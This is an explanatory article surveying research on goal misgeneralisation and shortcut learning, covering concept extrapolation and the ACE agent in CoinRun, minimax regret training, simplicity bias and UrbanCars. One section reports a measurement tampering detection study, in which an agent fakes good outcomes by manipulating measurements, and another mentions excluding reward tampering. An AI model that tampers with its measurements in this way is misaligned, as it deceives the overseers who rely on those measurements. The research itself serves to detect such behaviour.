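$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

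The first is the probability of the path if an agent produced it by pursuing some reward function $R$, and the second is its probability if a device produced it by following some fixed rule $d$ with no goal. The weights $\eta$ give the plausibility of each reward function or rule before the path is observed. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward and the first probability is higher. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a negative log-probability of 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, where lower means more probable. For a policy that got lost, the figures were 72 and 69. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so for CoinRun the diagnosis relies on observing the agents' behaviour.

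### Concept extrapolation

Training on more varied levels helps only if someone can supply reward in them. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, proposes a way to proceed without that reward. He starts from what he calls model splintering, in which the concepts behind a goal break down as the world, or the agent's model of it, changes. Concept extrapolation is the task of extending those concepts across that change.

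Sometimes there is only one sensible way to extend a concept to new cases. A car in a new colour is still a car, and relativity has a recognisable counterpart to the earlier concept of energy. Other concepts can be extended in several ways. The everyday idea of temperature, for example, can be extended to the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, as in physics, or to a concept used in studying how people sense heat and cold.

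For a goal, one can put the situation as follows. Let $R$ be the reward in the training levels $\mathcal E$, and let $R_0$ and $R_1$ be two simple reward functions with

$$R_0=R_1=R\ \text{ on }\mathcal E,\qquad R_0\ne R_1\ \text{ on some new levels }\mathcal E'.$$

In CoinRun, $R_0$ rewards reaching the right-hand end and $R_1$ rewards reaching the coin. Standard training leaves the agent with only one of these goals. An agent that extrapolates concepts would form both, notice when they conflict, and then choose between them, act cautiously under both, or ask a person.

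Armstrong argues for this approach by noting that training data never cover every situation an AI system might bring about. As the system becomes more capable, its model of the world improves and it finds new ways to affect things. A goal still defined in the old terms will then no longer match what people wanted. Nobody can write out in advance what "flourishing" means in every possible future, so the system has to extend such concepts as it goes. Armstrong therefore considers this problem central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He thinks no theory shows whether it can be solved, and that only experiments will show which methods work.

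A set of labelled examples can be extended in many ways. Armstrong's experiments suggested narrowing these down by using unlabelled data to see which features sometimes occur separately and which always occur together. Suppose images of one handwritten 0 above another are labelled 0, and images of one 1 above another are labelled 1. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but a network could just as well use the upper left curve of either digit, or any of hundreds of other fragments. If the unlabelled data contain many images with a 0 above a 1, the useful distinction is between the upper and lower digits. If they contain images in which the left and right halves of a digit do not match, a different distinction is useful.

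DivDis, by Lee and colleagues, follows the same plan for classifiers. Armstrong had proposed CoinRun and image classification as test cases in a December 2021 post about finding their "multiple ground truths".

### The ACE agent in CoinRun

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) to test the idea on an agent. For comparison, they trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. A second baseline agent chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right.

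The ACE agent learned in several stages.

1. It trained on levels with the coin at the right, and collected examples of situations that did and did not bring reward. Each example consisted of the last two frames of the game and a grey bar that encoded the action.
2. It explored 50 levels with the coin at a random place, moving mainly to the right, and saved the first 50 time steps of each. It received no reward there.
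3. The ACE algorithm compared these new frames with the rewarded and unrewarded examples, and produced two reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person saw two images, one that scored highly under each reward function, and picked the one that showed the intended goal.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

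Armstrong and colleagues also trained a "prudent" version of the agent that maximised the average of the two reward functions, without a human choosing between them. They tested the agents on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Baseline, random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
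| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% |

The baseline scores so well because many coins lie on the agent's way. The standard agent beat the baseline by 3.6 points, perhaps only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, while the ACE agent beat the baseline by 16.2 points. The ACE agent's behaviour also changed as expected. In one level, both agents jumped over the coin, but the ACE agent then turned back for it while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. In another level, where monsters stood behind the coin, the standard agent stayed at the left while the ACE agent went straight for the coin.

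The prudent agent's score is almost exactly halfway between 59.13% and 71.70%. If an agent rewarded for going right would score like the standard agent, then an agent that pursued one of the two reward functions, picked at random, would collect about as many coins on average as one that pursued both. In this test, caution protects against ending up with the wrong goal but doesn't raise the average score.

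The size of the gain is harder to interpret because the ACE agents practised on levels with randomly placed coins and the standard agent did not. The comparison doesn't include a standard agent that practised on such levels with the reward for going right, which would show how much of the gain comes from the new goal. It also doesn't include an agent trained on such levels with the true reward, which would show how much of the remaining 28% is due to the difficulty of the game. The scores are also not comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

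Armstrong and colleagues stress that the agent gets no reward information from the new levels. However, the person's choice between the two images is information about the intended reward, and without it the agent could not have known that the coin mattered more than the wall. A single binary answer was enough in this game, which had only two candidate goals, both known to the researchers in advance. The experiment does not show how well the method would work with many candidates, or with goals nobody had thought of.

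Armstrong and colleagues describe ACE as a proprietary algorithm. Their paper doesn't give its loss function or its procedure for generating hypotheses, so readers also can't check how the agent arrived at its two reward functions.

### A published version, and a test on language models

The version of ACE that Daniels and colleagues published in 2025 covers classifiers with two classes, so the CoinRun agent may have used something different, although several researchers worked on both. If $T_{01}$ contains the $k$ unlabelled examples on which the two heads come closest to answering 0 and 1, and $T_{10}$ those closest to the reverse, its loss on unlabelled data is

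$$\frac1k\sum_{x\in T_{01}}\left[\ell(0\mid x,\theta_1)+\ell(1\mid x,\theta_2)\right]+\frac1k\sum_{x\in T_{10}}\left[\ell(1\mid x,\theta_1)+\ell(0\mid x,\theta_2)\right].$$

Here $\ell(y\mid x,\theta_i)$ is the usual classification loss of head $i$ for the answer $y$. The user's lower bound on how often the two features disagree determines $k$.

The choice of bound affected the results, although in theory any bound below the true rate should work. Across six datasets, a bound of 10% gave the best results of any method when the features disagreed on 10% of the unlabelled examples, but did less well as they disagreed more often. A bound of 50% was best when the true rate was 50% or more and poor when it was lower. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several bounds and keeping the highest one that does not make the validation loss much worse. They used test results to help set the threshold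 for "much worse", so the procedure still needs testing on fresh data.

On the ordinary Waterbirds dataset, where some training images contradict the shortcut, ACE with a bound of 50% reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.9%, against 67.7% for DivDis and 51.1% for standard training. The gap between ACE and DivDis is small compared with the variation between runs. ACE was clearly better at recovering the second feature, the background, which one of its heads recognised with 90.7% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for DivDis.

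Daniels and colleagues also applied the method to language models, in a task closer to the problem of candidate goals. In measurement tampering detection, a model has to judge whether a good outcome is real or was faked by an agent that manipulated the measurements. On trusted data the measurements are always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the measurements indicate a good outcome" are the same label. On untrusted data the two can differ, and roughly 10% of the examples were fakes.

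In this task the two heads can disagree in only one direction, because the agent never tampers when the outcome is already good. Daniels and colleagues therefore used only one of the two sums in the loss. This also determines which head to keep, since the head for the real outcome is the one that outputs "no" wherever the two differ. In CoinRun a person supplied this information with one click, but here it comes from an assumption about how tampering works.

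They trained models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters on two datasets from an existing benchmark. The best method on both was a probe for evidence of tampering, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.985 and 0.961. ACE came within one point of the probe on the first dataset. On the second it fell short of the probe but clearly beat DivDis. The probe can learn from individual measurements that contradict one another, whereas ACE used neither these nor any measurements from the untrusted data. ACE might therefore be more useful against an agent skilled enough to leave no such contradictions. The models are small by current standards and classify outcomes instead of pursuing them, so the result does not show that a language model can act on several candidate rewards.

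### Training on the levels with the most regret

Methods that can obtain reward in the new levels have no need to keep two goals. Their difficulty is that levels in which the goals conflict may be so rare that the agent hardly learns from them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose to seek them out. They measure an agent's regret, the reward it forgoes compared with the best possible behaviour. If $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, its regret there is

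$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Standard training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest,

$$\min_\pi\max_\theta G^R(\pi;\theta).$$

If a mouse always runs to the corner of a maze, but the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the levels and is worth 1, the mouse loses at most 0.01 on average. This loss is so small that training can easily fail to correct it. But an adversary that picks levels to maximise regret will choose those where the cheese is elsewhere, and the mouse loses up to 1 in each of them.

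Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of both halves of this example. Rewards are scaled so that the total lies between 0 and 1, and a policy counts as good enough if it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value of its training objective. If the goals conflict in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of levels, some policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere is good enough for standard training. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and whether training finds it depends on biases such as simplicity bias. No such policy is good enough under minimax regret. The policy can observe which level it is in, so one policy could in principle be optimal in every level, with a worst regret of zero. A good enough policy therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and so at most $\varepsilon$ on average in any later mixture of levels.

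Real training can only approximate the adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two approximations, both of which store levels where the agent's estimated regret is high. The simpler one can only replay levels that turned up by chance, while the other, called ACCEL, also makes small edits to them. They tested both methods in three grid mazes, with conflicting levels making up 0.001% to 10% of the training levels.

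Agents trained with the standard method pursued the wrong goal until conflicting levels made up about 10% of the total in two of the mazes, and about 1% in the third. In CoinRun 2% was enough, so the threshold depends heavily on the task. In the maze where the cheese usually lies in the corner, agents trained with each of the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels were conflicting. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact knowledge of the best possible reward in each level, produced robust agents in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested.

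Outside simple mazes, the best possible reward in a level isn't known exactly, so regret has to be estimated. The practical estimate is the highest reward the agent has ever achieved in the level minus its current average reward. If the agent has never done well in a level, the estimate is low even though the true regret is high. This happened in a version of keys and chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than standard training.

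The approach assumes, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge, that the agent can train in levels where the goals conflict and that those levels reliably reward the intended goal. The approach does not require knowing the wrong goal in advance, which is an advantage over tests designed around a known shortcut. When the training mix had no conflicting levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create some. In CoinRun, a designer would need levels with the coin in other places and a reward for reaching it. ACE also needs such levels, but it does not need the reward in them.

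### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Tu Trinh and colleagues (2024) for cases where no conflicting level is available before deployment. Trinh and colleagues study agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert for the best action, with a penalty for asking. Such an agent doesn't need a list of candidate goals. It also doesn't need to know what people want in general, because the expert only has to say what to do now.

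The drawback of asking for actions is that the agent may have to ask again each time it is unsure. The ACE agent asked once which goal was right and could then apply the answer in every later level. An agent that asks for actions also has to recognize when it should ask. A level with the coin in the middle contains only familiar objects, so an agent that has learned to ignore the coin might not detect anything unusual. Disagreement between two candidate goals over which action to take would be a more specific sign that it should ask, provided that the agent has kept both goals.

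### When the right goal is missing from the list

Generating several goals helps only if one of them is the intended goal. Benoit and colleagues found that hypotheses can be diverse and still all be wrong, and CoinRun has more candidate goals than the two that ACE produced. In experiments by Langosco and colleagues, the critic assigned high value to the end wall rather than to the coin or to moving right. The wall is always at the right-hand end of ordinary levels, so 50 unlabelled levels could not distinguish reaching the wall from moving right. The difference would matter in a level with a wall in the middle.

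In the AXRP interview, Armstrong replies that the right goal should rank high among the simple explanations of the data. Suppose an AI system learns from videos of happy people. The hypothesis that its task is to produce such videos will always fit the data best, because the videos are the data. The hypothesis that its task is to make real people happy fits slightly less well, but it is far simpler than a theory that connects the videos to share prices or the moons of Jupiter, and a system with a good model of the world would find it early. Someone could then rule out the first hypothesis and keep the second. Armstrong says he strongly believes that the right goal will rank high but has not proved it. If he is right, a short list of candidate goals would usually include the right one. The evidence from image classifiers is mixed, because the regular rules that networks found there were mostly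 not the ones people had in mind.

Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the heads in ACE, like those in DivDis, can differ over an irrelevant property of the new data. The two candidate goals may then be a familiar shortcut and a meaningless alternative.

### When caution leaves nothing to do

Keeping more candidate goals makes it more likely that the right one is among them, but it also makes it harder for the agent to be both cautious and useful. Suppose an agent has ten candidate goals and ten useful actions, and each action is harmful under exactly one goal. If the agent may take only actions that are harmless under all ten goals, it can't take any of the useful ones.

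How much this matters depends on how the agent combines the goals. The prudent ACE agent used the average, which is not very cautious. An action worth 10 under one goal and −4 under another has an average of 3, so it beats an action worth 2 under both. An agent that looked at the worst case would choose the second action. Armstrong suggests adding up the logarithms of the rewards, which builds in diminishing returns. If an agent divides its effort between two goals, with a share $x$ for the first, it then maximises

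$$\log x+\log(1-x),$$

which is greatest at $x=\tfrac12$. Neither goal gets everything, and neither gets almost nothing. Armstrong argues that most human values combine well in this way. People disagree about how to weigh the *Mona Lisa* against human lives, but hardly any answer leads to a world without art or a world without people.

The method breaks down when goals are direct opposites. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, gave the example of someone who wants a high bank balance. That could mean wanting it high for ever, or wanting it high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and low from then on. Let $r$ be the balance after that point, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its value is $r$ under the first goal and $1-r$ under the second. The average of the two is one half whatever the agent does, so it can't be used to choose between actions. The sum of their logarithms is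 greatest when the account is half full, although the goals are best met by a full account and an empty one respectively.

Armstrong accepts that strictly opposed values do not combine, and calls the conservative mixture a placeholder for a full method. The main reply is that an agent should disregard such reversals unless there is evidence for them. Someone who wanted the balance to fall at a certain date would probably have mentioned it or made plans. Without such evidence, the agent can dismiss the idea, just as scientists dismiss the theory that gravity will reverse next Tuesday. This removes many artificial candidates, but it requires the agent to judge which changes are relevant. Armstrong notes that people easily judge that a longer blockchain doesn't matter and that a loss of consciousness would.

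### When people cannot judge the options

The question in CoinRun was easy to answer from a picture of each goal. Pictures would not help with other goals. A real happy person and a video of one can look identical on a screen, so whoever answers the question would need to know how each situation came about. With a more abstract goal there may be nothing to show, and the system would have to explain the options in words. People would then depend on the system to describe its own candidate goals fairly, which is part of what the question was meant to check.

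Armstrong lists several ways to go beyond simple feedback: working out what people would say under better conditions, defining reward tampering in advance and excluding it, or starting from people's general principles and fitting their particular preferences to them. Which to use is an open question, and Armstrong expects some to fail immediately. The tampering experiment by Daniels and colleagues is a small example of excluding a goal by its structure, without human judgement of individual cases. It worked because the researchers could state exactly how the two hypotheses would differ.

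Minimax regret training has this problem too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a designer's reward function may be wrong in the rare levels where goals conflict, and an adversary that seeks out those levels would then train the agent on the mistakes. They suggest that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain in such levels, which would combine the two approaches. The adversary would find situations where the candidate goals disagree, and the agent would have to act safely there without knowing which goal is right.

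## When the simpler feature is the better one

Most of the methods described so far push a network to learn a feature it would otherwise neglect. This helps on stacked images and collages because their designers chose the harder feature as the core one. In other data, the neglected feature may be noise or a complex, unreliable cue, and the network performs better by ignoring it.

### Protection against fitting noise

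Seven binary inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so a rule that assigns yes or no to every combination has 128 answers. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained networks on 64 of the answers and tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ rules match all the training answers, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than guessing on the test answers.

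Networks do much better when the true rule is simple. Let $K$ be the length in bits of a compressed list of a rule's answers. The number of rules with a given $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, while the probability that a randomly initialised network computes any particular one falls roughly as $2^{-K}$. The few simple rules together are therefore about as likely as the many complex ones.

Mingard and colleagues weakened this bias by giving networks with tanh activation functions larger starting weights. These networks typically found rules more complex than the true one, and they generalised significantly worse when the true rule was simple. When the true rule was very complex, networks with and without the larger weights did poorly. Even with the larger weights, networks were about $10^{25}$ times more likely to start with one of the simplest rules than with an average one, so a very strong simplicity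 bias can still be too weak for good generalisation. Most of the remedies in earlier sections are narrower, because they block one feature and let the network find the simplest rule among those that remain.

A preference for simple rules can also help on unfamiliar inputs. In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on pictures of circles that varied in size, colour and background. The training pictures covered four of the eight combinations, and the generator drew the other four correctly. The team then trained small networks to copy three numbers from input to output, using only inputs near four corners of a cube. The networks also copied correctly at the other four corners. Networks forced to give different answers there had larger weights, the study's measure of complexity.

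Ge and colleagues prove that a learner with a suitable complexity penalty recovers the right model if that model is the simplest one that fits the training data. This condition held easily in their experiment because the wrong rules were arbitrary distortions. It fails on the stacked images, where the simplest rule uses only the digit.

Penalizing large weights to protect a model against noise can even make it rely on a shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study linear regression in which the label depends only on the core feature and random noise. With enough data and no penalty, the model on average learns no dependence on the shortcut. Adding a penalty often improves predictions on ordinary test data, but it also shifts some weight onto the shortcut, which is correlated with the core feature. They prove that the penalty with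 the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where reliance on the shortcut is positive and increases with the penalty. Anyone who tunes the penalty on ordinary validation data will therefore tend to choose a model that partly uses the shortcut.

### When a complex feature pays for itself

The theory of Marty and colleagues, which treats learning as compression, predicts when a network will change features. If a model $p$ takes $L(p)$ bits to describe, the expected cost of describing $N$ labels with it is

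$$J(p,N)=L(p)+N\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(y\mid x)\right].$$

The first term is a fixed cost, and the second grows with every example. If model 2 is more complex than model 1 but needs fewer bits per label ($h_2<h_1$), it becomes the cheaper one at

$$N^*=\frac{L(p_2)-L(p_1)}{h_1-h_2}.$$

Suppose a network can classify animals by background colour, by shape, or by small marks that identify each camera and so reveal what it usually photographs. In this example, with invented bit counts, the colour rule takes 50 bits to describe and leaves 0.8 bits of uncertainty per label, the shape rule takes 450 and leaves 0.6, and the camera rule takes 4,450 and leaves 0.2.

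| Total cost in bits (invented) | Colour | Shape | Camera marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | **850** | 1,050 | 4,650 |
| 5,000 examples | 4,050 | **3,450** | 5,450 |
| 20,000 examples | 16,050 | 12,450 | **8,450** |

The shape rule takes the fewest total bits only between 2,000 and 10,000 examples. With fewer examples, the network uses colour, a simple shortcut, and with more it uses camera marks, a complex shortcut that fails on a new camera. That range may not exist. If the shape rule itself took 4,000 bits, the network would switch directly from colour to camera marks at about 7,300 examples, and no amount of data would make it learn shape.

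Marty and colleagues tested both transitions with small networks that judged whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one experiment, shape always predicted the right label and colour predicted it 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when trained on little data and on shape when trained on more.

In the other experiment, shape predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. Colour had opposite meanings in two halves of the data, so it was useless by itself. But the last column of pixels in each image held one of 50 patterns specific to that image's half, so a network that memorised the patterns could tell which meaning colour had. The networks relied on shape most at intermediate amounts of data, and with more data they used the patterns instead.

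To estimate a feature's description length, the researchers trained networks on growing datasets in which only that feature was informative, and added up how much worse these networks predicted new labels than the final network did. Across settings, the predicted and observed points at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976, although the actual switches were gradual. By this measure, a feature is simple if the same kind of network learns it from few examples. The theory therefore predicts how features compete from how quickly a network learns each one alone, but it does not explain why one is easier to learn. The experiments also cover only toy images and candidate rules that use separate features.

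If the theory holds more widely, a method that suppresses the easiest feature is useful below the window. Inside the window, the same method would push a network away from the core feature and towards the camera marks. Above it, a stronger simplicity bias, or even a smaller training set, could help. More varied training environments reduce the window's lower limit because they make the simple shortcut less predictive. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining can also reduce this limit, since a pretrained network already contains part of the description of a complex feature.

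### Adjusting the bias in large image models

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* examines CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with text. Its measure separates an image into low frequencies, which carry gradual changes in brightness and colour, and high frequencies, which carry fine detail. The procedure blends one frequency band of an image step by step towards that of an image from another class. It adds up the changes in the logit along the way and divides by the distance between the two bands. The strength of the simplicity bias is the ratio of the two sensitivities,

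$$\frac{S^{\text{low}}}{S^{\text{high}}}.$$

The researchers adjusted the bias in two ways. In ResNets, they used smoother activation functions in place of the usual ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Smoothing can only strengthen the bias. In a vision transformer (ViT), they rescaled the normalisation layers, which can strengthen or weaken it. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the ratio for a ResNet-50 rose from 1.59 with ReLU to 2.42 with the smoothest activation.

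| Task | ResNet-50: original → best | ViT: original → best |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and two newer test sets | 90.7% → 92.1% (stronger bias) | 93.7% → 94.0% (stronger) |
| Wildlife cameras, familiar and new (F1 score) | 34.9 → 36.6 (stronger) | 35.3 → 36.7 (weaker) |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 79.7% → 81.3% (stronger) | 91.4% (unchanged) |
| CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack | 41.2% (unchanged) | 21.7% → 32.5% (weaker) |

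The best setting depends on both the task and the network, but the evidence on distribution shift is weaker than the averages suggest. At the ResNet-50's best setting for wildlife images, the score on new cameras fell from 27.4 to 27.0, and the whole gain came from familiar cameras. The ViT's score on new cameras rose from 24.7 to 26.6 whether the researchers strengthened or weakened the bias, which looks more like noise than evidence for either direction.

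Weakening the simplicity bias may have improved results under attack only by making PGD less effective, as logit squeezing did. Under Pixle, an attack that rearranges pixels without using gradients, the unmodified ViT did best.

The paper also reports tests that changed the activation function of pretrained ResNets without further training. Accuracy rose from 56.1% to 61.5% for a ResNet-101 detecting tumours from a text description of the classes. On most of the other datasets, the best setting improved accuracy by less than a percentage point or not at all. None of these tests has a planted shortcut, so they show how much simplicity bias suits a task but not whether the models used the core feature.

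### Learning the activation function

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learn the bias from data by optimizing the network's activation function. They define the function by its heights at about 50 points, joined by straight lines, so it can take almost any shape. An inner loop trains a new network with the function fixed, and an outer loop then adjusts the function to reduce the network's loss on held-out examples. Each round uses new starting weights and a new split of the data, so the finished function can replace ReLU in later training runs.

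To measure a network's complexity, they follow its output $f$ along straight lines between pairs of training examples and add up all the rises and falls:

$$\mathrm{TV}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2}\int_{x_1}^{x_2}|f'(x)|\,dx.$$

The learned activation functions gave little improvement in image classification. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. ReLU was much less suitable when the network had to output the class as a number on a scale. On photographs of house numbers, the learned activations raised accuracy on this task from 42.9% to 54.1%, and the better networks computed more complex functions.

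Ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees on tabular data, where a small change in one column can change the answer abruptly. Learned activation functions closed this gap on average across 16 datasets, although low complexity was still best on some of them. The largest gains came on arithmetic-like tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division. A single activation function learned jointly on 22 such tasks averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

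Teney and colleagues also tested a ten-class task in which each image combines a digit and a photograph. ReLU networks again relied on the digit alone. The researchers learned two activation functions, one on validation images in which only the photograph was informative and the other on images in which only the digit was. Each function made the network rely more on the half that was informative in those images, so what counts as simple depends partly on the architecture.

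As with the feature sieve, the validation images determined which feature the networks relied on. The result also depended on stopping early, because with enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on the digit. Their accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on images where only the photograph was informative.

### Letting the network learn the shortcut fully

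Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, report a case in which a stronger shortcut led more networks to learn the right rule. Small transformers read five whole numbers from 0 to 19 and had to classify their sum as odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. The researchers varied how often this gave the right answer in training. They tested the networks on 2,048 sequences for which the shortcut was always wrong, and counted a run as successful if the network at some point classified all of them correctly.

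| Successful runs out of 30 | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Two layers, one attention head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Two layers, two attention heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

Chou and Hoang explain this by shortcut saturation, in which gradient starvation helps the exceptions because they keep their gradient when ordinary examples lose theirs. When the shortcut was right 90% of the time, the average gradient from exceptions was about 9 times that from ordinary examples in the one-layer networks, and about 17 times in the two-layer networks with two heads.

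The gradient from the exceptions is about nine times as large as the gradient from ordinary examples, but ordinary examples are nine times as common, so the exceptions do not dominate training. In the one-layer networks, the two gradients pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. Weighted by their shares of the data, they had relative strengths of 0.90 and 0.88, so they nearly canceled and the network was stuck. In the two-layer networks that succeeded, the gradients were no longer opposed. The exceptions could apparently change the network without undoing what it had learned from the other examples, which is presumably why the extra layer helped.

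Another possible explanation is that the shortcut let networks start with an easy part of a hard rule. Working out whether the largest number is odd is one step in working out whether the sum is odd. By the time the successful networks relied most on the largest number, they had already learned to represent odd and even. The networks trained at 50%, where the shortcut carries no information, had to learn the rule from scratch, and they failed even though no misleading feature distracted them.

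A version that used remainders after division by three fits both accounts. The shortcut was the first number's remainder, which would match the label a third of the time by chance. Two-layer networks with two heads succeeded in 28 of 30 runs when the shortcut matched the label 15% of the time, in 27 when it matched half the time, and in none when it matched a third of the time.

The success was often unstable. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached a perfect score at the 90% setting, but 15 of them later went back to the shortcut. An extra layer did not always help either. When the shortcut was the largest number's remainder after division by three, one-layer networks succeeded in up to 15 of 30 runs and two-layer networks in at most 8.

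### When to block a shortcut

Saturation can work only if the training set contains exceptions to the shortcut. The stacked images have none, so blocking the digit is more promising there. The exceptions must also be too numerous or too varied to memorise. Chou and Hoang had about 1,600 at the 90% setting, far more than Waterbirds contains. The network also needs enough capacity to keep the shortcut while it learns the other rule, and enough training time, which in some runs meant more than 10,000 passes through the data.

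Blocking a shortcut works best when it leaves the core feature intact. In the number task, blocking the shortcut also damages the core feature, because the largest number is part of the sum. Erasing whether this number is odd would make the label almost impossible to predict. Penalizing large logits would preserve that information, but would also stop the network from becoming confident enough for the shortcut to saturate.

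Reweighting the exceptions to have as much total weight as the other examples makes the shortcut uninformative from the start, much like the 50% setting, in which the two-layer networks mostly failed. If saturation is what matters, group DRO should do worse on this task than standard training at the 90% setting, but it should do better if it starts only after the network has learned the shortcut. Both predictions are untested, since Chou and Hoang did not try reweighting or any other method against shortcuts.

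## Whether reliance moves to another shortcut

Most of the tests described so far contain one known shortcut, so they cannot show whether a network that stops relying on it then relies on the core feature or on a different shortcut. Natural data often contain several shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection adds. One dataset can easily contain both kinds. For example, waterbirds really do appear on water more often, whereas a photographer's signature might appear only on pictures of waterbirds because of where someone found the pictures.

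### An example with two shortcuts

Suppose that a linear model predicts a label $y$ with variance 1 from a core feature and two shortcuts. Each feature equals the label plus independent noise, with variance 1 for the core feature and 0.25 for each shortcut. Least squares then gives feature $j$ the weight

$$w_j=\frac{1/\sigma_j^2}{1+\sum_k 1/\sigma_k^2},$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of its noise. The weights are 0.10 for the core feature and 0.40 for each shortcut. If some method removes the first shortcut perfectly, the weights become 0.17 for the core feature and 0.67 for the other shortcut, which therefore gains most.

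The table gives the average prediction for examples with $y=1$, so a negative number is a wrong answer. A shortcut misleads when it equals $-y$ plus noise.

| Test examples | All features | First shortcut removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut misleads | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Only the first misleads | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Only the second misleads | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both mislead | −0.70 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

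The method would look like a complete cure on a test where only the first shortcut misleads, and like a small improvement where both do. The harm appears only when the second shortcut alone misleads. Distinguishing a real gain from a shift to another shortcut therefore requires test sets that vary each shortcut separately.

The second shortcut has four times the weight of the core feature both before and after the removal, so the model does not rely on it more relative to the core feature. It does more damage because the first shortcut no longer cancels it. A real network could also start to learn a shortcut that it had neglected before. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these two cases, so one would have to change each feature separately and compare how far the logits move.

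### Cars, backgrounds and objects

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset for testing whether reliance moves from one shortcut to another. Each image shows a car in the centre, a background, and a second object on the right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, the background and the object each match the car's class 95% of the time, independently of each other. For example, an urban car might stand in an alley next to a fire hydrant. Both shortcuts point to the wrong class in only 0.25% of these images.

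Worst-group accuracy mostly measures performance on images where both shortcuts mislead, so Li and colleagues instead report three gaps, one for each shortcut and one for both together. Each gap is the difference between accuracy on images where the shortcut or shortcuts mislead and accuracy on data distributed like the training set.

| UrbanCars, gap in percentage points (Li and colleagues) | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
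|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix (pastes patches between images) | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Spectral decoupling | −15.0 | −3.6 | −36.1 |
| Two networks (Nam and colleagues) | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for 1 epoch | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for 2 epochs | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Group DRO, background labels | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
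| Group DRO, object labels | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Group DRO with labels for one shortcut more than doubled the gap for the other, but it reduced all three gaps when it had labels for both. The gap for images where both shortcuts mislead shrank even when the gap for one shortcut grew, except with CutMix. The linear example has the same pattern, so a larger gap for one shortcut does not prove that the networks learned more about that shortcut.

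The results for Just Train Twice depend on when each shortcut is learned. After one epoch (a pass through the training data), the standard network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. A first network stopped after one epoch therefore makes mistakes mostly on images with misleading backgrounds, and giving those images more weight corrects that shortcut. Stopping one epoch later shifts the correction to the object. Someone who knew of only one shortcut would probably choose the setting that reduced it and not notice the other.

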